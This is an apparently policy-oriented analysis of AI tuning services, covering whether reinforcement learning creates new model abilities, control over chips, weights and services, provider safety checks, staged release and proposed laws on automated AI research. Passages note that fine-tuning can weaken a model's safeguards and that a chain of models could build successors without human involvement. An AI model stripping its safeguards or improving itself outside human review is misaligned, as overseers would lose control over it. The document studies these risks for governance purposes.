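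Forecasting is also a clear case of spread. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes a model with 8 billion weights that, after RL on questions generated from daily news, forecast as well as the untuned gpt-oss-120b. The training brought an existing level of performance to a model one-fifteenth the size, but it didn't raise the best available performance.

### Does RL create ability or draw it out?

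Bridgewater and Mantic both relied on RL. If RL only makes a model more reliable at things it could already sometimes do, the developer of the base model (the model before RL) limits what customers can achieve. If RL can create new abilities, customers could in principle go past that limit.

#### The case that RL only draws ability out

Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt,

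pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is over 99%, because it will almost certainly solve both at least once in 256 attempts. After RL, the model solves one problem 90% of the time and the other never. Its pass@1 rises to 45%, while its pass@256 falls to 50%. The trained model is much more likely to succeed on a first attempt but can solve fewer problems.

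Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that RL models solved more problems than their base models when given few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. This held for maths, programming and questions about images. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version at 128 attempts. Six RL algorithms gave similar results, but distillation from a stronger model did add new ways of reasoning.

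Lucky guesses probably don't explain the base model's success, although a model with hundreds of attempts can hit the right number by accident. Yue and colleagues read the base model's working on the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a guess would almost never pass all the tests.

#### The reply from longer training

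Critics argue that these RL runs were too short. According to *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), they say researchers often stop after a few hundred steps, before a model has had time to find anything new. ProRL, the best-known attempt at longer training, runs for many more steps on a wide range of tasks and periodically resets the reference model used to limit how much the trained model changes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that ProRL kept expanding what the model could solve on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar problems, but levelled off on others.

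In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a team of practitioners reports that its base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and its RL model solved 19. The team concluded that more RL would only sharpen the same abilities and cancelled a planned longer run. This may have been a sensible way to save money, but the longer run could have shown whether the critics were right. The team acknowledges that a recipe like ProRL might still expand a model's abilities.

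#### What the 2026 studies add

Most of the 2026 evidence for new abilities comes from tasks in which the model uses tools or gets outside help. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight model to answer questions by searching a set of documents. They gave it 64 attempts at each test problem, with up to five searches per attempt. The table shows how many of 100 problems of each type the model solved at least once.

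| Type of problem | Before RL | After RL | Newly solved | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, without search | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

The training included no maths, so the three gains and three losses on maths problems give a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. On the search questions, the model gained ten problems and lost two. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so this is reasonable but not strong evidence of a real improvement. Supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 training problems lowered the score on the hardest search questions from 77 to 73, so the extra data alone doesn't explain the gain from RL.

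*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect in another search agent. After three rounds of RL, the agent did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. But the base models in Yue and colleagues' study often needed far more than sixteen attempts to catch up, so KARL's base model might also have caught up with more attempts.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a way to use the hardest problems, which give GRPO no training signal because every attempt fails. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts. They trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions and then ran ordinary RL. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary RL alone lowered it by 0.5 points.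 The improvement is large for so few worked examples, but the new reasoning came from the teacher, which fits Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers the most convincing way to reconcile these results. Qu argues that the answer depends on what the base model can already do:

- If the model sometimes produces a full solution, RL makes that solution more frequent.
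- If it has all the separate skills but never combines them, RL may teach the combination, though only if training produces at least an occasional success.
- If it lacks a necessary skill, it needs other training first.

In Qu's tests on small models and artificial tasks, some models that could do every separate step still learned nothing from RL, because they never produced a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples that combined the steps was enough for RL to start working.

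Part of the disagreement is about words. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) accepts that RL can help create abilities, but attributes them to the whole system, including search, interaction and new information. Zhai and colleagues call their result an expansion of ability, even though they found that RL mainly shifted the model towards strategies it already had.

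The distinction matters less for long tasks. Suppose a job has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will finish the job without an error about 1% of the time. If RL raises its reliability to 98% per step, that becomes 67%. The model may have learned nothing new at any step, yet it now usually finishes a job that it almost never finished before. Such RL could push the frontier forward even if Yue and colleagues are right.

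Customers would find it hard to test whether longer RL creates new abilities because long runs need so much compute. Thinking Machines Lab's RL run for Inkling 2 Small used 2,048 GPUs for nine days and made more than 17 million attempts, according to *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. That is about 440,000 GPU-hours, far more than most customers would use for tuning.

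### Better base models need less tuning

Improvements to a base model also benefit everyone who tunes it. When Thinking Machines Lab launched Inkling 2 Small in November 2026, it compared the model with its predecessor, Inkling-Small, on an investment-analysis task built from public earnings calls. The lab trained both models on Tinker for 200 steps with the same data and algorithm, searched for a good learning rate for each, and averaged three runs. Inkling 2 Small matched its predecessor's 200-step score after 75 steps and finished with a higher score.

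The saving in computation is smaller than the saving in steps. Inkling 2 Small uses 17 billion weights for each token, compared with 12 billion for its predecessor, so each token takes about 1.4 times as much computing. Its 75 steps are three-eighths of its predecessor's 200, but they would need a little over half the computing if the attempts were equally long.

One likely reason for the faster learning is that a better base model wastes fewer problems by failing every attempt. With eight attempts at each problem, a model that succeeds 2% of the time fails every attempt on 85% of problems, while one that succeeds 15% of the time does so on only 27%. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) supports the general idea, because base models with a higher pass@k generally also had a higher pass@k after RL. However, Qu cites a study in which models that scored higher after supervised fine-tuning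 sometimes ended up worse after the same RL.

The 75-step result comes from one task that the vendor chose, and the saving could be larger or smaller on another task. The result also shows ability passing mainly from base models to tuners. A customer who switches to Inkling 2 Small benefits from the developer's better pretraining and RL without discovering anything.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

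The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and the gap varies a lot between tasks. In one test, 凤凰网 reports, Opus 5.5 sped up GPU code by a factor of 18.8, compared with 6.0 for Inkling 2 Small and 5.7 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. But on a leaderboard for website design, Inkling 2 Small scored slightly above GPT-6 Astra. The gap therefore seems larger in work that matters for AI research than in some everyday uses.

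The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In early November, Kimi K3.1 Pro led them with a score of 46 on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Small scored 31, the highest of any open-weight model from outside China. The lab doesn't present its models as the frontier, and its *Inkling* (2026) said in July that the first Inkling was not the strongest model available, "open or closed".

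A customer who tunes an open-weight model starts behind the frontier and has to catch up on the chosen task. Bridgewater and Mantic did this with private labels and specialised software. Tuning a model to be better at everything would be much harder.

### Indirect routes to the frontier

#### Published methods

Tuning services publish training methods that anyone can copy, including the leading laboratories. One example is on-policy distillation. Ordinary distillation trains a student model to imitate text that a teacher model generated, whereas in on-policy distillation the student generates the text and the teacher assigns a probability to each token. The student therefore gets feedback on its own mistakes, and far more feedback than a single score at the end would provide.

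Bridgewater combined this method with RL by adjusting the reward for each attempt:

adjusted reward = reward − β × average of (ln p_student − ln p_teacher)

p_student and p_teacher are the probabilities that the two models gave each token, and β sets how much the teacher matters. If the student typically gave its tokens twice the probability that the teacher did, the average would be ln 2, or 0.69. With β at 0.1, the attempt would lose about 0.07. This discourages the student from drifting into text that the teacher finds unlikely.

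Bridgewater's teacher was an earlier version of the same model, not a stronger outside model. Every 20 steps, the current version became the new teacher if it had reached a new best score on validation data. Accuracy was 84.7% with this method, 81.6% when the original model stayed the teacher throughout, and 72.4% without distillation. But removing either of two other changes to the recipe also cut accuracy to between 72% and 75%, about the same as with standard GRPO, so distillation alone doesn't explain the gain.

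Thinking Machines Lab includes on-policy distillation in its public training recipes and used a version of it to improve Inkling 2 Small's behaviour. Among outside users, researchers at MIT developed a related method that uses expert examples to guide a model's learning from its own answers. The MIT method raised one small model's accuracy at using tools from 42.9% to 70.6%, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning raised it to 63.2%.

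In these cases, methods spread among users and smaller developers. None shows a leading laboratory improving its best model with a method it learned from a tuning service, and such laboratories may well have had similar methods already.

Open-weight models also spread ability because developers can train on their output. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the first Inkling's final training phase used data from Kimi K2.5 and other open models. Inkling 2 Small was trained partly on Kimi K3's output. This helps developers who are behind catch up but does little for those in front.

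#### More researchers

Some evidence suggests that letting more people run training experiments produces useful ideas. Thinking Machines Lab says several of its recipes came from early customers and researchers it gave grants to. The Muon optimiser from the NanoGPT speedrun was later used to train very large models, but the speedrun is a public contest, not a tuning service.

It is much less certain that more experimenters will speed up the frontier. Most studies of what RL adds used models with about 7 or 8 billion weights, and their results may not hold for models a hundred times that size. Small studies could still save the leading laboratories some expensive experiments, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

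#### Competitive pressure

Competitive pressure is the most speculative way tuning services might push the frontier forward. If customers can replace a frontier model with a tuned one that costs a fourteenth as much to run, the leading laboratories might respond by improving their models faster. But they might also earn less and have less to spend on chips. Tuning services also compete with them for chips and researchers, so it is unclear whether the overall effect would be to speed up or slow down frontier progress.

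## Who controls these tools, and what can they refuse?

The leading laboratories control the most powerful tuning tools and can use them on their own models without a tuning provider's permission. Everyone else's freedom to tune a model depends mainly on whether they can download it. OpenAI and Microsoft can choose who tunes GPT-5, but anyone with enough chips can tune an open-weight model, and its maker can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

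### Control at each layer

#### Chips and data centres

Most tuning services run on Nvidia's chips. Google and Amazon also design their own, as does Huawei in China. A chip maker can refuse to sell or make a customer wait, but after the sale it normally can't see what the chips are training. A data-centre owner keeps more control because it can close an account or stop a running job. The largest owners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google in the US, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent in China.

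When Tinker launched, it ran on Thinking Machines Lab's own clusters, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker*, but the company's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) allow some or all of the service to run on other companies' infrastructure. The company also depends on Nvidia. Their partnership includes a commitment to at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, according to the news site Forkast, and The Tribune lists Nvidia among the company's investors.

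#### The base model

The maker of a closed model can refuse to let anyone tune it. It can also set conditions for customers who reach the model through another company's cloud. For example, AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* requires users of Anthropic's models to comply with Anthropic's usage policy and its list of supported countries. In May 2026 the software company Tessl reported that businesses could still tune Claude through Amazon and Gemini through Google.

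The maker of an open-weight model can refuse to let others tune it only before publishing the weights. Many of these makers are Chinese, and American tuning services rely on their models. Tinker added Moonshot's Kimi K2 in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Snowflake offers Alibaba's Qwen and Z.ai's GLM alongside Google's Gemma. Microsoft put DeepSeek V4 in its model catalogue in May 2026. These services already hold copies, so the Chinese makers can't easily withdraw the models.

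Developers of open-weight models can withhold the weights of their next model or remove some of its abilities before release. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Alibaba issued the latest version of Qwen, its flagship model, without weights in November 2026. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their newest models before release. Alibaba also runs a large cloud business, so it can sell access to the new Qwen while keeping the weights, much as OpenAI does with its models. China's government may soon have a say in these decisions too, under draft export rules reported in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

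#### Training software

Control is weakest over reinforcement learning software. Three widely used packages are veRL, which began at the Chinese company ByteDance; SkyRL, from a group at Berkeley; and TRL, from Hugging Face. All three are free, and their licences let anyone copy and change them. Their developers could stop publishing updates, but existing copies would still work.

The same scripts can often run on rented machines. Snowflake accepts scripts written for popular open-source packages, and the SkyRL group was among Tinker's first testers, according to Inc. Russia. The leading laboratories, however, can keep both the code and the methods in their own training software secret.

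#### The service

A tuning service can drop a model, limit a customer's use or close an account. Thinking Machines Lab reserves the right to do any of these without notice. Either side can also end the agreement at any time, for any reason, by writing to the other. The company then tries to keep the customer's data and downloadable weights available for 30 days, unless it ended the agreement because the customer broke the rules.

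#### The tuned weights

Thinking Machines Lab claims no ownership of the changes a customer makes to one of its models, but it still owns the original. If the model comes from another company, that company's licence applies. Crusoe, a cloud company that tunes open-weight models, gives customers the tuned weights in a standard file format so they can run the model anywhere, according to Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development*.

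The changes made by tuning a model are of little use to a customer without access to the base model. A LoRA adapter works only with the model it was trained on, so a customer who downloads an adapter for a closed model still needs the model owner's permission to use it.

### Four ways to tune a model

| Arrangement | Who can refuse | What the user has if access ends |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory's private tools | The laboratory, or its suppliers of chips and computing | The model and the tools |
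| A closed model on its owner's service | The owner, at every stage | The training data, but no working model |
| An open-weight model on a rented service | That service, though others may accept the job | Any weights already downloaded |
| An open-weight model on the user's own machines | Chip sellers beforehand, almost nobody afterwards | The model and the tools |

#### Private tools

A laboratory can keep a tool to itself for as long as it likes. Google was using AlphaEvolve on Gemini's training code by May 2025 but didn't make it generally available to cloud customers until July 2026. Anthropic's staff now work with models that nobody outside the company can use. A laboratory can also withhold evidence of how well its tools work, as Anthropic did when it removed details from METR's report.

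#### A closed model on its owner's service

OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning shows how much customers depend on a model's owner. According to its schedule, OpenAI turns away new fine-tuning customers, and since 2 July it has also refused new jobs from organisations that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days.

Customers lose their existing tuned models when OpenAI retires the base models. OpenAI scheduled tuned versions of o4-mini, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to shut down on 23 October 2026. It recommends replacing a tuned o4-mini with GPT-5.6 Terra, but its *Supervised fine-tuning* lists only three GPT-4.1 models that customers can tune on examples. A customer who spent months building a grader for o4-mini can keep the data, but has to prompt the new model or tune another company's model.

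Microsoft's invitation-only tuning of GPT-5 may end soon. It uses the August 2025 version of the model, which OpenAI plans to remove from its own service on 11 December 2026, although Microsoft could keep it longer.

#### An open-weight model on a rented service

If Thinking Machines Lab refuses to serve a Tinker customer, the customer loses time and may have to rewrite some code. If the company dropped a model that a customer was using, the customer could take the downloaded weights to another service and continue, which OpenAI's customers can't do. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimated that Tinker leaves users with about 90% of the control over algorithms while removing about 90% of the infrastructure work, Inc. Russia reported.

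#### An open-weight model on the user's own machines

Free software packages such as veRL and TRL run the same training loop as a tuning service, but the user supplies the chips and fixes any faults. No provider sees the data or can stop the run.

How practical this is depends on the model's size. At two bytes per weight, a model with 4 billion weights takes up 8 gigabytes and fits on one ordinary graphics card. Thinking Machines Lab's first Inkling has about a trillion weights, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*. It needs about 2 terabytes of memory, or two machines with eight H200 chips each, before any training starts. Compressed versions need less. Few university groups own such machines, so for the largest open-weight models, a data-centre owner can usually still refuse the work.

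### What providers check

#### Who the customer is

At launch, OpenAI offered reinforcement fine-tuning for o4-mini only to organisations that had verified their identity, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1*. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says the company may also block individual users whose activity suggests dangerous work in biology or chemistry.

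Thinking Machines Lab requires customers to give accurate account details and confirm that they aren't on a sanctions list, majority-owned by someone who is, or based in a banned country. A false statement would break the agreement, but self-declaration is a weaker barrier than an identity check.

#### What the customer wants to do

Thinking Machines Lab bans illegal uses of Tinker and any use that it alone judges harmful. Customers also may not use Tinker to develop competing products. Under the standard terms they may not upload legally protected data, such as health or financial records, though large customers can negotiate a separate agreement that overrides these terms.

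The rules barely restrict AI research. Thinking Machines Lab forbids bots that send requests faster than a person could with a web browser, but exempts scripts that use Tinker's programming interface as documented. A tuning agent can therefore run experiments on Tinker all night. The ban on competing products could apply to a customer building a rival general-purpose model, but probably not to an academic studying a new training method.

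Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) also covers people who download or modify Inkling. It bans uses such as weapons development and attacks on power grids, but the company can't monitor how people use the model on their own computers. An independent operator has posted a copy, *Inkling - Independent Apache 2.0 Mirror*, under the standard open-source licence with no added restrictions. Someone who downloads that copy may never see the policy.

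#### Training data and graders

OpenAI screens training and test data automatically when a job starts, according to its reinforcement fine-tuning guide. Microsoft also scans training data. If it finds harmful content above a set severity level, it stops the job, tells the customer which categories caused the failure and doesn't charge for it.

These filters can make mistakes. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that OpenAI had rejected a dataset for several newer models after accepting the same data for GPT-3.5. The customer said OpenAI's own moderation tool had flagged nothing in it, even at a very strict setting. This is one customer's account, and the dataset isn't public.

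OpenAI and Microsoft run the customer's grader themselves, so they could inspect it. Microsoft's published limits mainly protect its systems. For example, a grader written in code can't use the internet and must finish within two minutes. Microsoft is also testing graders that run on a customer's own server, which would let the customer keep the code private. With Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker, the grader always stays with the customer, so the company can't inspect it directly.

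#### The finished model

Tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, as *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found. OpenAI and Microsoft therefore test tuned models before customers can use them. OpenAI tests for 13 categories of harmful output, including threats, advice on committing crimes and instructions for self-harm. If a model fails too often in any one category, OpenAI blocks it and tells the customer which category it failed.

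Some borderline results will depend on luck. The 2025 study found that, across 150 tuned versions of two models, safety scores could change with the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training, even when the data and settings stayed the same. Testing many categories also makes a wrongful failure more likely. If a harmless model had a 1% chance of wrongly failing each of OpenAI's 13 categories, and the errors were independent, it would fail at least one of them 12% of the time. OpenAI doesn't publish its real error rate. In another forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a model failed with the same data and settings that had passed before, and someone replied that OpenAI had since rolled out a fix.

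None of the 13 categories concerns AI research, so a tuned model would not fail for being unusually good at writing training code.

Thinking Machines Lab's terms for Tinker don't require a tuned model to pass a safety test before the customer downloads it. The company may monitor customers but doesn't have to. These rules are much lighter than OpenAI's, though stricter tests would achieve less on Tinker, because a customer who failed them could tune the same open-weight model elsewhere.

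### Staged release

Thinking Machines Lab can refuse more while it keeps a model's weights to itself. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (31 July 2026) explains how it intends to use that period. Before widening access, the company asks whether the model is safe, including after someone removes its safeguards. It also asks whether the outside world is ready, for example whether organisations can fix software flaws before attackers use the model to find them.

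A company could widen access to a model in stages, first letting people use it through a monitored service, then letting them tune it on the company's machines, and finally publishing the weights. Thinking Machines Lab already separates use from tuning in some cases. Its *TML Free Research API Tier Terms of Service* allows users to send requests to its models but not to tune or download them.

Hosted tuning is a useful middle stage because outsiders can discover what a model does after further training while the company can still monitor use, suspend accounts or withdraw the model. The company loses that control once it publishes the weights. Hugging Face reported that free software such as vLLM and llama.cpp could run the first Inkling on the day it came out.

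#### From Inkling to Inkling 2 Small

The company had used a simple version of this approach before it published the policy. On 15 July it released Inkling's weights but held back those of the smaller Inkling-Small for more testing, Axios reported. By the end of the month it had released Inkling-Small's weights too. Thinking Machines Lab ran its own tests, including a fine-tuning study to find the worst the models could do, and four outside organisations looked for problems such as help with weapons, hacking and sabotage. The company concluded that the models were unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

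On 5 November Thinking Machines Lab offered Inkling 2 Small through Tinker with closed weights. Customers could start tuning it straight away, but only on the company's machines. The Tribune reported that the company planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing.

A week gives testers time to finish their work and report a serious problem, but it leaves everyone else little time to build defences, which is the policy's other purpose. The company argues that stages must move quickly because AI does, and Inkling 2 Small was well behind the best Chinese open-weight models, so a longer delay might have achieved little. The policy will be harder to keep to when the company has a model that leads the field and loses customers by delaying its release.

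If every developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than the open-weight models already available, each release makes the next one easier to justify. Small increases in risk could add up to a large one without any developer breaking its own rule. Thinking Machines Lab's question about whether the world is ready could prevent this only if the lab sometimes decides that it isn't.

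### Do privacy promises limit what providers can see?

Privacy promises mostly limit what a provider may do with a customer's data. Thinking Machines Lab promises not to use customers' content to improve its own technology or share it with others for that purpose. But it can still review the content, by machine or by hand, to check that customers are following the rules. It can also use technical records, such as data on how customers use the service, to develop new products.

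A tuning provider could use the prompts, attempts and scores that pass through its machines to work out much of what a hidden grader rewards. The Snowflake tutorial described earlier, for example, produces 4,000 scored attempts at maths problems, and anyone reading them could tell without seeing the grader that it rewards correct answers. A provider could also run the tuned model, because the adapter is on its servers.

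Volume is a bigger obstacle to human review than privacy. At one minute per attempt, a reviewer would need 67 hours to read all 4,000 attempts from a training run of about 20 minutes. Providers therefore have to rely on automatic filters and small samples. These may catch a customer who is plainly training a model for fraud, but if a run improves a model's programming skills, it would be hard to tell whether the customer wants a better office assistant or a better AI researcher.

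Some designs let customers keep more from the provider. AlphaEvolve's customers don't have to show Google their test data, because they score the programs themselves. Google still handles the program being improved, because its models write the new versions. Only tuning on one's own machines keeps everything from the provider. Crusoe's service can trace every tuned model back to the exact data and settings used, Help Net Security reports. This helps customers repeat experiments, and would also help anyone investigating a misused model, if the records survive and the investigator can access them.

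### How concentrated is control?

Control over tuning open-weight models is fairly dispersed. At least six American companies offer tuning as a service: Thinking Machines Lab, Amazon, Snowflake, Together AI, Baseten and Crusoe. If one turns a customer away, the customer can try the others or use free software, so no single provider can stop a determined customer with enough money.

Competition among the six services is less robust than it appears, because they share suppliers. At least four of them offer Qwen models. If Alibaba keeps its best models closed from now on, all four will lose access to them at once, though they could turn to Kimi, GLM or Inkling. A shortage of Nvidia's chips would also affect most of the six at the same time, leaving customers with fewer alternatives.

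Control is far more concentrated at the frontier. Only a few companies can tune the strongest models with the strongest tools, and they decide how much to share of both the models and the tools. Google comes closest to controlling every layer, with its own chips, data centres, Gemini models, code optimiser and cloud service. OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on outside suppliers of chips and computing. Those suppliers could in principle refuse to supply them, but they earn a lot from the business, and several have invested in the laboratories they supply.

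## Could these tools be restricted, and would that slow progress?

Governments could restrict tuning services, but that would barely slow progress on the strongest models, because the leading laboratories use their own tools. Current laws mostly require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and their compute thresholds are far higher than the amount almost all tuning uses. Limiting how laboratories use their newest models in research could slow progress on the strongest models, but the limits proposed so far would probably delay it by weeks or months rather than years.

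### What the law covers now

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training data. A company that modifies someone else's model can take on these duties too. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission set the threshold at more than one-third of the compute that trained the original model. If the modifier can't find out how much that was, a fixed threshold applies instead. For models in the Act's "systemic risk" class, which normally starts at 10^25 FLOP, the fixed threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

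The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. A company above the threshold has to document its changes, and for a systemic-risk model it also has to assess and reduce the risks, but the duties don't stop anyone from tuning a model. The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the market, so it is poorly suited to an unreleased model that a laboratory uses only to help build the next one.

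#### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, so a laboratory can't avoid the law by shifting computation from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties under SB 53. They must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This summary is the duty in these laws that comes closest to covering automated AI research, but a company can comply without saying how much faster AI has made its work. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company like Anthropic, which raised $81 billion in a November share sale.

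New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The version legislators first passed also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for distilling it cost more than $5 million. A test like that suits tuning better than a count of total operations, because a small model can learn a lot from a large one with little compute.

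#### Federal bills and the White House accord

Congress is considering a national version of the state laws. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi describes the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in the summer of 2026. The bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports and reports on risks from internal use, and it would create an emergency shutdown power. It would also permanently override state laws on the subject, so if the Commerce Department official responsible for enforcing it chose not to act, the states couldn't act instead. Zvi hadn't yet read the bill in detail.

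On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies also signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that Trump's executive order on AI should go further and require tests for dangerous abilities, including automated AI research, according to *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026).

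#### Cloud customers and remote chips

Export controls restrict which chips an American company can ship to China, but a Chinese company may be able to rent the same chips in another country. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement relied on an executive order by President Biden that Trump revoked a year later.

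The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. It would let the government control remote use of restricted chips much as it controls exports. Amodei was still calling for limits on China's remote access to data centres at the end of November, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He also backs three bills on chips and chip-making equipment. Zvi identifies them in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security bills.

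Identity checks would affect tuning services more than any of the compute thresholds do, because a provider can check customers even for small jobs. The checks would mainly stop foreign customers from using American services, but a customer turned away by Thinking Machines Lab could still tune Qwen or Kimi on a Chinese cloud.

#### Chinese open-weight models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. They recommended barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models instead, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*.

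These are recommendations rather than law. If Congress adopted them, an American company with no federal contracts or sensitive infrastructure could still tune Qwen, but a federal contractor would have to switch to a weaker model such as Inkling 2 Small. Some customers' tuned models would be worse, but the recommendations wouldn't limit the tools that Anthropic, Google or OpenAI use on their own models.

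### Why compute thresholds miss most tuning

One can estimate the compute in a training run from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Agents in PostTrainBench get ten hours on one H100, which has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second in the number format commonly used for training. At 40% utilisation, that gives

1 × 36,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP

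This is about 700,000 times below the EU's threshold of 10^25 and 7 million times below the 10^26 threshold in California and New York. Much larger tuning runs are also below these thresholds. The table shows rough estimates for four runs described earlier.

| Tuning run | Estimated FLOP | Times below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflake's GSM8K tutorial | 5 × 10^16 | 200 million |
| One PostTrainBench run | 1.4 × 10^19 | 700,000 |
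| DeepSeek's R1-Zero | 1.3 × 10^22 | 800 |
| RL for Inkling 2 Small | 6 × 10^23 | 16 |

The R1-Zero figure assumes 8,000 tokens per attempt. The Inkling figure assumes 2,048 H100s at 40% utilisation for nine days, and could be several times higher with newer chips.

The EU's one-third rule compares the compute used for tuning with the compute used for the original training, but it still misses most cases. DeepSeek pretrained the model behind R1-Zero on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The RL run that trained it to reason used only about 0.4% as much compute. An outside company doing the same RL run would have used less than one-eightieth of the rule's threshold.

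The rule is also stricter for small models than for large ones, which are the most likely to be dangerous. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, so the 4-billion-weight version took roughly 9 × 10^23 FLOP. An RL run as big as Inkling 2 Small's would use well over a third of that, but it would add just 6% to the compute of a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. Crossing the one-third line for the larger model would take about 2.3 million H100-hours, or nearly $6 million at an assumed $2.50 an hour.

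Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. A high-end gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 would need only about two and a half days to do as much computing as a PostTrainBench run. A threshold low enough to catch such a run would also cover vast numbers of harmless jobs, many of them on private machines that regulators cannot see.

Compute is also a poor guide to what a tuning run achieves. In PostTrainBench, the same ten hours brought a huge gain in function calling but very little in competition maths. Fixed compute thresholds also weaken over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that needed 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would need about 4 × 10^23 three years later. The newest frontier models would still be above the threshold because their developers keep adding compute.

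A law restricting tuning would therefore need to use a criterion other than compute, such as a model's tested abilities, the developer's size or the purpose of the work.

### Limits on laboratories' own use of AI

#### The employees' letter

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter about automated AI research. They warned that progress could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

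Zvi reprints the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and points out that the signers asked for the means to slow down later, rather than for a slowdown now. This probably helped attract signatures. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and it soon had more than 1,300 signers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted in a newsletter that they included staff of Thinking Machines Lab.

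In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, identify three claims behind the request: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be seriously risky, and the option to slow down is a good response. Someone can doubt the first claim and still support the request. They favour preparations that would have little downside if the risks turned out to be exaggerated.

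#### A wait of 60 to 90 days

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies should slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlined a law that would apply only to frontier companies and would include risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. Under this law, the government could block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model if the risk was unacceptable.

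The most important part for automated research is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later frontier models. A government agency could extend the period, and Diario TI reports that safety work would be exempt. Amodei wants to prevent a chain of models that build their successors without human involvement, but still allow ordinary uses of AI such as filtering data and speeding up calculations.

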